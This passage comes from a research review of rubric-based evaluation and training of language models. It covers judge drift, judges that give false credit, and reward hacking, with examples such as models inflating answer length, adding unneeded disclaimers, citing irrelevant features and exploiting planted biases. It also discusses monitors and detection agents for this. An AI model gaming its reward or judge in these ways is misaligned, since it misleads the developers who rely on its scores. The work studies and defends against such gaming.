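| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some proposals would enter or leave the top 30% even if the same judge scored everything twice. Replacing the judge increased this turnover by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The change in average score would have been a poor indicator of the added turnover, since Gemma had the largest increase but no clear change in its average score.

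Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

s = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here each z is the judge's assessment of one quality, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight the judge gives that quality. The constant b sets the judge's general severity, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. If only b changes, every proposal's score moves in the same direction and a conversion formula can correct the scores.

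A change in the weights is harder to repair. Suppose the old judge weights soundness at 0.6 and novelty at 0.4. Proposal A, which gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, scores 6.4, and proposal B, which gets 5 and 8, scores 6.2. If the new judge swaps the weights, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.8. No conversion that preserves the order of the new scores can put A back ahead of B. Researchers cannot observe the real weights, but Gemma's behaviour fits this pattern better than a simple change in severity. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

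In the worst case, a judge stops distinguishing between outputs. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. When asked to list defects without scoring the proposals, it could still tell sound ones from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the model reviewed code.

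Zhang and Yang propose catching such failures before a new judge enters use by running about 200 trial calls on a fixed set of reference items. The developer should withhold the judge if its scores have bunched together, rescore old outputs if the ranking has changed by more than ordinary noise, and use a conversion formula if the judge has only become stricter or more lenient. When they tried the test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it indicated that the new judge was stricter but could still separate good proposals from bad, and a larger rescoring confirmed this. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases, and a conversion formula reduced that to 19%. The result is encouraging, but the researchers formalised the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and a developer would need reference items from their own field.

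### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest precaution is to date each version of the rubric and record which judge model applied it. This takes almost no effort, but it divides a series of results into periods that readers cannot safely compare. A developer who locks the rubric avoids this break but leaves known gaps in it.

Regrading old outputs with the new version of the criteria makes scores comparable again. Suppose model A meets 7 of 10 equally weighted criteria and scores 70%. The developer adds two criteria, and a later model B meets 7 of the original ten and both new ones, for 75%. B seems better, but A would also score 75% if its old outputs meet the two new criteria, which the developer can learn only by regrading them. The developer must have kept those outputs, and must pay human graders again if people made the original judgments. A judge that scores each criterion in a separate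 request needs to check only the two additions, while one that gives an overall verdict must regrade each output in full.

Holding back some outputs until the criteria are finished guards against overfitting, but it leaves people fewer examples to learn from while they write the rubric. Each held-back set also works only once, because a developer who finds a fault in it and adds a criterion for that fault needs new outputs for the next test.

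### Rubrics that change during training

Training makes the problem more pressing because the model's outputs keep changing. A fixed rubric may miss new faults, or the model may learn to game it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current model and the other from an earlier version. The language model looks for differences that the human-written rubric does not cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which count towards the reward.

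They motivate the method by splitting the true reward U into criteria in the rubric, E, and implicit criteria outside it, I:

U = Σ w·f over E + Σ w·f over I

As in the scoring formulas, w is a weight and f is a verdict of 1 or 0. Training on the rubric alone pushes the model in a somewhat wrong direction, with an error of at most a constant times the total absolute weight of the criteria in I. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so the error could grow if the language model invents one that reflects only its own preferences.

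A changing rubric does little harm within a training step, because the same criteria apply to all the answers that the algorithm compares. Rewards from different steps are harder to compare, because a rise could mean better answers or easier criteria. To measure progress, Rezaei and colleagues used separate questions with fixed human-written rubrics and none of the added criteria. On general questions, training with the updated rubrics gave a final score of 63.2, compared with 61.0 for training on the human-written rubrics alone. On expert questions, the scores were 41.5 and 39.2.

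The improvement looks larger on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. The win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for answer length, so longer answers seem to explain much of the larger increase.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, add and remove criteria while training a model to write research reports. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes initial criteria for each question, which stay in place throughout. During training, it reads the report-writing model's current answers and adds criteria for their strengths and faults. For example, if the report-writing model learns to copy retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise that.

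The system then drops any added criterion on which all the current answers score the same, since it cannot help choose between them at that step, and keeps those that separate the answers most. But the model may later lose an ability that a dropped criterion used to check, and the system may not write that criterion again. The permanent set offers some protection against this.

Because the list of criteria keeps changing, Shao and colleagues also rely on outside tests. The model's average score on four benchmarks whose rubrics people had written or checked rose from 53.9 before this stage of training to 65.6 after it. That comparison covers the whole stage, so it does not show how much of the gain came from updating the criteria.

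Updating criteria also takes computation. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) refines a separate rubric for each question over several rounds, and lists the growing amount of computation this requires as a limitation. The method also relies on a language model to compare answers, and these comparisons may fail when the model cannot verify the answers' quality, as with complex code.

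## What happens when a model is trained to score well on a rubric?

When no program can check an answer, developers have often trained a separate reward model on people's choices between answers. These models need many comparisons and tend to reward superficial features such as length. A rubric provides a reward that people can read and that covers several aspects of quality, but training with one also reinforces answers that scored well by mistake.

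### What rubric rewards improve

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 questions in medicine and, separately, in science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, scored them. The best results came from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than models trained on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

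GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may come from answers that score higher with that judge without being medically better. The GPQA result largely avoids this problem because the test has an answer key.

Explicit aggregation, which adds up separate verdicts, did less well overall than asking the judge for a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues gave each essential criterion a weight of 1, each important one 0.7 and each optional one 0.3. An answer could therefore make up for a missing essential fact by meeting one important and one optional criterion. A judge that gives a single rating can still mark the answer down for the missing fact, but nobody can check whether it did. The researchers accept that the sum is easier to interpret and leave developers to choose between the two methods.

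A smaller experiment helps to show where the improvement comes from. The model trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and answered 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

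Using only a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, as did using a rubric written without a reference answer. Much of a rubric's value in training may therefore come from showing the judge what a good answer contains, which an example can also do.

### Fooling the judge and exploiting the rubric

A trained model's score can exceed the quality of its answers for two reasons, which a simple identity separates:

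judge's score − intended quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − intended quality)

A better judge can reduce the first difference, which comes from crediting criteria the answer doesn't meet, but not the second, which comes from the rubric. In the example of the child's fever, a judge makes a mistake if it awards the points for a dose by body weight when the answer only says to "give the right dose". The answer loses no points for its false claim about antibiotics because the rubric doesn't mention it.

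Mahmoud and colleagues studied the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the model's answers to 300 test questions per subject. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, and its verdicts did not affect training. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

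To measure how much of the model's apparent progress was false, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel judges reject only the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is cautious because the rate would be zero if even one panel judge accepted that criterion.

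| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel did not recognise most of what the model appeared to learn late in training with the weak judge. Larger versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

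A rate of 65% covers only new credits, so it does not mean that 65% of the model's score was false. The rate may also have risen partly because fewer correct credits remain to gain once a model has learned the criteria it can actually meet, which leaves the judge's random errors as a larger share of new credits.

But that cannot explain why the answers stopped improving. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but only about 60% as much as training with the strong judge.

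### How judges give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 false credits and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The fever question can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires a dose and the time between doses, and the judge passes an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion requires a warning against aspirin, and the judge passes an answer that merely recommends paracetamol.
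- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires the temperature at which a baby needs a doctor, and the judge passes general advice to see a doctor if worried.

The judge's prompt told it to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part. Even so, the most common specific error, at 32.9% of cases, was passing a criterion when the answer missed part of it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than one model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two judges, and a single model described every failure.

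The panel also consists of models, so the researchers compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which measures agreement from 0 to 100 and weights passes and failures equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, within the panel's range. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore be disagreements between equally good judges.

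### From slower progress to decline

Longer training can do more harm. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded each model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. In medicine, Claude's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores.

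| Model size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average late in training | Science, peak | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

A single best score is usually slightly higher than a later average, but the declines of 16 to 22 points in science are too large to be mainly due to that. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer also reached the length limit, which may have lowered the scores further.

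Yang and colleagues base their argument on the direction of the two curves, not on the assumption that Claude's verdicts are correct. If GPT-4o-mini were more lenient by a fixed amount, its score would be higher throughout, but both scores would still move together. A fixed bias therefore cannot explain why one score rose while the other fell. Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the empty templates make that explanation less convincing.

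### A warning sign without a second judge

A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that requires only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and the rubric)]

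Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The researchers call this the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the model has the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

Within each of the four training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero at step 250, when the panel's score was 0.379. By step 450, the panel's score had fallen to 0.360, but the training judge's score was at or near its highest, so a developer who relied on that judge would have had no reason to stop training. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run.

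In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when the model's prompt included the rubric. That is about twice the best score the model reached after training with the weak judge, without the rubric in its prompt. The untrained model could meet most of the criteria when told what they were, so much of the training may have taught it to guess what rubrics usually reward.

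The gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how close the model has come to answers written for that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving while other evidence suggested the answers had become worse.

### When the judge is accurate but the rubric is incomplete

That evidence came from comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's on the same 500 questions. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

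| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged longer answers because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something. During training, the weighted share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about avoiding faults or checking that statements were true, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a sentence about consulting a doctor to almost any medical answer, whether or not the person needs it.

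As answers to a given question met more of the criteria for including something, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims stayed roughly the same. The decline in factual correctness was measured on a scale that counted false claims, so an answer with five or more received the lowest rating however many correct claims it made. A reader might reasonably prefer answers with fewer false claims, but the decline does not show that the model had become less careful about each statement.

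Mahmoud and colleagues call the judges without the rubric "rubric-free", which is misleading because their prompt also stated criteria, including conciseness, the quality that fell most. The prompt asked them to rate the five named qualities before giving a holistic overall score, and described what different ratings meant. It also told them to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

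The experiment therefore compares two sets of written criteria, and no person compared the answers. It gives good evidence that the training rubrics left out qualities that a general standard includes. All three judges agreed on the direction of the change, and relevance also fell. But the 78.4% figure could change considerably if the prompt put less emphasis on errors in long answers.

The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 407 of the 718 questions where both sets of judges had a majority. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns avoiding faults or checking facts. That cannot explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the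 judges who gave the rating did not have them. A likelier reason is that the answers to these questions lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

A stronger training judge reduced the harm without removing it. GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers trained each of the four main models only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

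Adding a few criteria about mistakes may not help either. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without "pitfall" criteria in its rubrics. The researchers suspect that the language model that wrote the rubrics could not predict which mistakes mattered.

### A test with an exact answer

All these experiments measure quality by one model's judgment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower task, in which a program can calculate the true score. A security policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it.

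The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the answer cites:

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Recall is 1, but precision is only 3/8, so the true score is 0.55. A reward based only on recall gives this explanation full marks, much as a rubric does when it only lists things to include.

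The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on several rewards. Its true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they trained the model twice.

| Reward during training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 |
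| Recall alone | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| The true score's formula, with an AI judge identifying the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The two rewards that did not penalise irrelevant features taught the model to cite more of them. On new cases, the recall reward was 0.974 while the true score was 0.692. This is direct evidence for the mechanism that Mahmoud and colleagues could support only with correlations. The explanations also became shorter, from about 65 words to 57 in one run, so a test that measured only length would have missed the added irrelevant features.

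Using an AI judge did no measurable harm in this experiment. But Claude Haiku only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than deciding whether medical advice meets a complex criterion. The formula also still penalised irrelevant features, and the researchers trained only one model this way.

The evidence that a flawed reward lowers the true score is stronger than the evidence for how much it does so. In the original experiment, rewarding sufficient features lowered the true score by 0.218 compared with training on the exact reward. In ten further runs on different software, some with another model, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and was statistically clear in seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

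### Which weaknesses a model finds

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average quality stays the same or falls. To make this visible, the researchers planted one known bias at a time:

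training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5·b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a favoured word or phrase, a warm closing, self-praise or a fixed format. The ordinary judge's score is a proxy for true quality, although that judge, Qwen3.5-27B, will have its own biases.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use the warm tone on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely wrote such answers for those tasks and so rarely received the bonus.

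For each of the other six features, the researchers calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. This is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
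| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model picks up such a feature while learning the task, and the bonus then makes the model use it more often. Six runs are too few to rule out a simpler explanation, such as how often the model used each feature to begin with. If the pattern holds, the features a model exploits first will be hard to recognise as faults, because they first appear in good answers.

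The model usually exploited a bias quickly once it had found it. The format was an exception, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

How much a planted bias hurt the model's score depended on the bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for favoured words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for a warm tone raised it only to 43.2. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

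### Finding the problem in training records

Because the researchers had planted the biases, they could estimate when hacking began and test whether an AI agent could find that point from ordinary training records. They gave the agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the ordinary judge's separate score or any information about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature the model had learned to exploit, measured how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

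| Detector | Total error over the detected runs, in training steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
| Monitor that examines each step separately | 217 | 3 of 6 |

The agent was wrong by an average of 20 steps per run. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, did worse with the same underlying model, which suggests that the search procedure helped. The simple monitor examined samples from 16 steps without comparing them, and giving it the scores did not help it find the runs it had missed. A friendly closing line becomes suspicious only when it spreads to nearly all answers.

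The agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Claude Opus, so a developer could afford to use it routinely. It is less clear whether it would be reliable enough. The comparison included only the six runs in which the model exploited a bias and left out the two in which it did not, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted biases also left visible signs, such as repeated phrases. A model that learned to omit inconvenient facts would be harder to catch this way.

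The agent could also find the right time but give the wrong explanation. In one HealthBench run, the planted bias favoured closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". The version with Qwen3.5-plus placed the start of the problem only five steps too early and cited the phrase as evidence, but gave the cause as "length inflation". A developer who relied on that label might have penalised long answers and left the bonus for the phrase in place.

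## Does hiding, varying or rewriting the criteria reduce gaming?

A model can learn what a judge rewards by reading the criteria in its prompt or training documents, or by writing many answers and learning from the rewards which ones score well. For example, training can reinforce advice to see a doctor even if the model could not identify the criterion that advice meets.

Hiding a rubric prevents a model from reading the criteria, but not from learning them through rewards in training. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained had no rubric in their prompts, yet they learned to add the safety disclaimers that the rubrics rewarded. Secrecy may still protect a benchmark, where a model receives no reward for its answers.

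### When people have to guess the rule

The theory of secret criteria comes from research on people who face automated decisions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant can then change the features the rule uses, which takes money or effort. Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for people as they were before the change. In the paper's example, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which correlates with success at school, and parents respond by filling the attic with unread books.

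Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant, here a family applying to a school, and rejection is worth −1, so the family will spend anything less than 2 to be accepted. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will then buy at most 39. If the school publishes a threshold of 139, families that started with 100 books can reach it, but families that started with 99 would have to spend 2, which is not worth it. The school therefore judges every family correctly even though everyone knows the rule, but many qualified families have to buy books just to reach the threshold.

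The school can do this only because it knows what books cost. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here, but proved that the problem is computationally intractable in general. They accept that some cases may need secrecy but consider it fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

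Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when a designer adopts a rule that allows for gaming but keeps it secret, so that people must estimate it from decisions they have seen. They define

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their estimate − error rate when people respond to the real rule

A small mistake in the estimate can have a large effect. If the school's threshold is 139 but families believe it is 138, those that started with 100 to 137 books will buy just enough to reach 138, and the school will reject them all. A family with 110 books that overestimates the threshold at 155 will decide that 45 more books cost too much, although it could have afforded the 29 it needed.

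In this model, secrecy changes verdicts only from acceptance to rejection. Some of these changes correct mistakes, but secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the public rule made. If the public rule is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 12%, at most 5% become right and at least 7% become wrong, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points. Secrecy always lowers accuracy if it changes more than twice as many verdicts as the public rule got wrong. If it changes fewer, it can help, and Ghalme and colleagues give examples where it does.

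They also simulated gaming with 20,222 real loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 past decisions to learn from, the increase was still about 4 points. The comparison assumes the lender designs its rule for applicants who know the rule. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could design its rule for them and avoid the problem.

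A model in training gets far more evidence than these applicants, enough to work out most of a hidden rule. In one typical experiment, described below, the judge scored eight answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 answers.

### Who pays for secrecy

Some of the simulated loan applicants would have done better if they had known the rule. One qualified for a loan on her original details, but nearly all her contacts on the platform had been rejected. She changed her details to fit what she inferred from their cases, and the lender rejected her. Another was just below the threshold and could have reached it, but misjudged how much she had to change. Applicants with few contacts did worst because they had the fewest cases to learn from.

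Hiding the criteria also blocks honest improvement. If a criterion describes something valuable, people and models should try to meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model did very well on medical questions once it could read the rubric.

Hiding the criteria prevents people from objecting to the reasons for a verdict, which German exam candidates can do. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rubric is sensible or whether the judge followed it.

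A designer can also disclose part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) analyses a designer who announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one of them. It argues that transparency can be useful, but that full disclosure is not always the best policy.

### Rewarding one task at random

Uncertainty about which criteria will count is an old remedy for gaming. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when his argument holds.

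Suppose a worker has ten hours to improve a report. An hour spent on clarity earns 1.2 points and an hour spent on accuracy earns 1 point, but only one of the two will count. After the work is done, the employer tosses a coin to decide which.

| Use of time | Points if clarity counts | Points if accuracy counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on clarity | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Five hours on each | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

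A worker who cares only about the average score will spend all ten hours on clarity. A worker who dislikes risk may prefer to divide the time. If this worker values a score at its square root, spending all ten hours on clarity is worth 1.73 on average, and dividing the time is worth 2.34. If the employer instead awarded half the points for each task with certainty, both workers would choose clarity alone, so the coin toss produces balanced work only from a worker who is averse to risk.

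Ederer and colleagues obtain the same result in a more general model. When the employer rewards one of two tasks at random and the worker puts effort into both,

difference in effort = ln λ / (r·β)

Here λ is how many times as burdensome effort is on the harder task as on the easier one, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and β is the rate of reward. As r falls towards zero, the difference grows until the worker abandons the harder task. In that case a transparent scheme is better for the employer, because a random one adds risk without improving the balance. A transparent scheme is also better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the employer doesn't value balanced effort enough.

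Like the worker who ignores risk, standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that random criteria will make a model's answers more balanced, though they could help in some other way.

### Dropping criteria during training

Yang and colleagues, whose models ended up writing repeated headings and placeholder lists, tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it randomly removes some of a prompt's criteria, always leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one request, so the method requires no extra judging.

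The criteria need not be secret. The software derives each random choice from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so someone with the code and training records could reconstruct which criteria counted.

The researchers' analysis agrees with the theory of the risk-neutral worker. Dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies an answer's average lead over the others by 1 − f, and a later rescaling of the rewards removes that factor. The remaining effect is noise, which is greater when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead of the average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 3 points, but the first is either 6 or 0, while the second is usually between 2 and 4. The extra noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion.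 The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the calculation ignores some effects of the rescaling.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the models late in training, on questions from other benchmarks.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
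| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout did better in most cases, but the medical gains are small and may not be reliable. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout runs, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1%, showing none of the first run's 3-point gain. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, since both dropout rates raised its score by more than 6 points. Its improvement was greatest on demanding criteria. By the end of training, for example, its answers met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons with half the criteria dropped, compared with 41.9% with the full rubric.

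Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. With half dropped, 35% of all graded criteria were still credited by the training judge but rejected by Claude, down from 43% with the full rubric. Peak scores were similar, especially in medicine, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain much less from dropout. But that requires a better judge, which is expensive to run throughout training. Dropping too many criteria is also harmful. With 60% dropped, the largest medical model did slightly worse than with the full rubric.

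Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the software independently drops each half the time, both disappear together only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped whole groups. This beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons they report. The largest gain again comes from the repeated medical case, and it depends on which runs they compare. Grouped dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1% in the later runs, but in the earlier runs grouped dropout scored 25.1% and ordinary dropout 26.2%.

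Dropout cannot reveal a fault that none of the criteria cover. For example, if the full rubric does not penalise a false claim about antibiotics, no subset of its criteria will either.

### When easy points make up for a serious failure

Another option is to change how the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up scores on separate criteria invites gaming because a model can make up for failing a difficult requirement by meeting several easy ones. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a model trained on such a total score replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

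The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

The earlier fever rubric gives 5 points for warning signs, 3 for a dose and 2 for fluids, and subtracts 4 for recommending aspirin. When each criterion counts separately, an answer that omits the warning signs but meets the other criteria scores (3 + 2 + 4)/14 = 0.64. If the warning signs and the avoidance of aspirin instead form one group worth 9 points, and the dose and fluids form another worth 5, the same answer earns nothing for the first group and scores only 5/14 = 0.36.

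The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Each figure for a trained model is the average of three runs.

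| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
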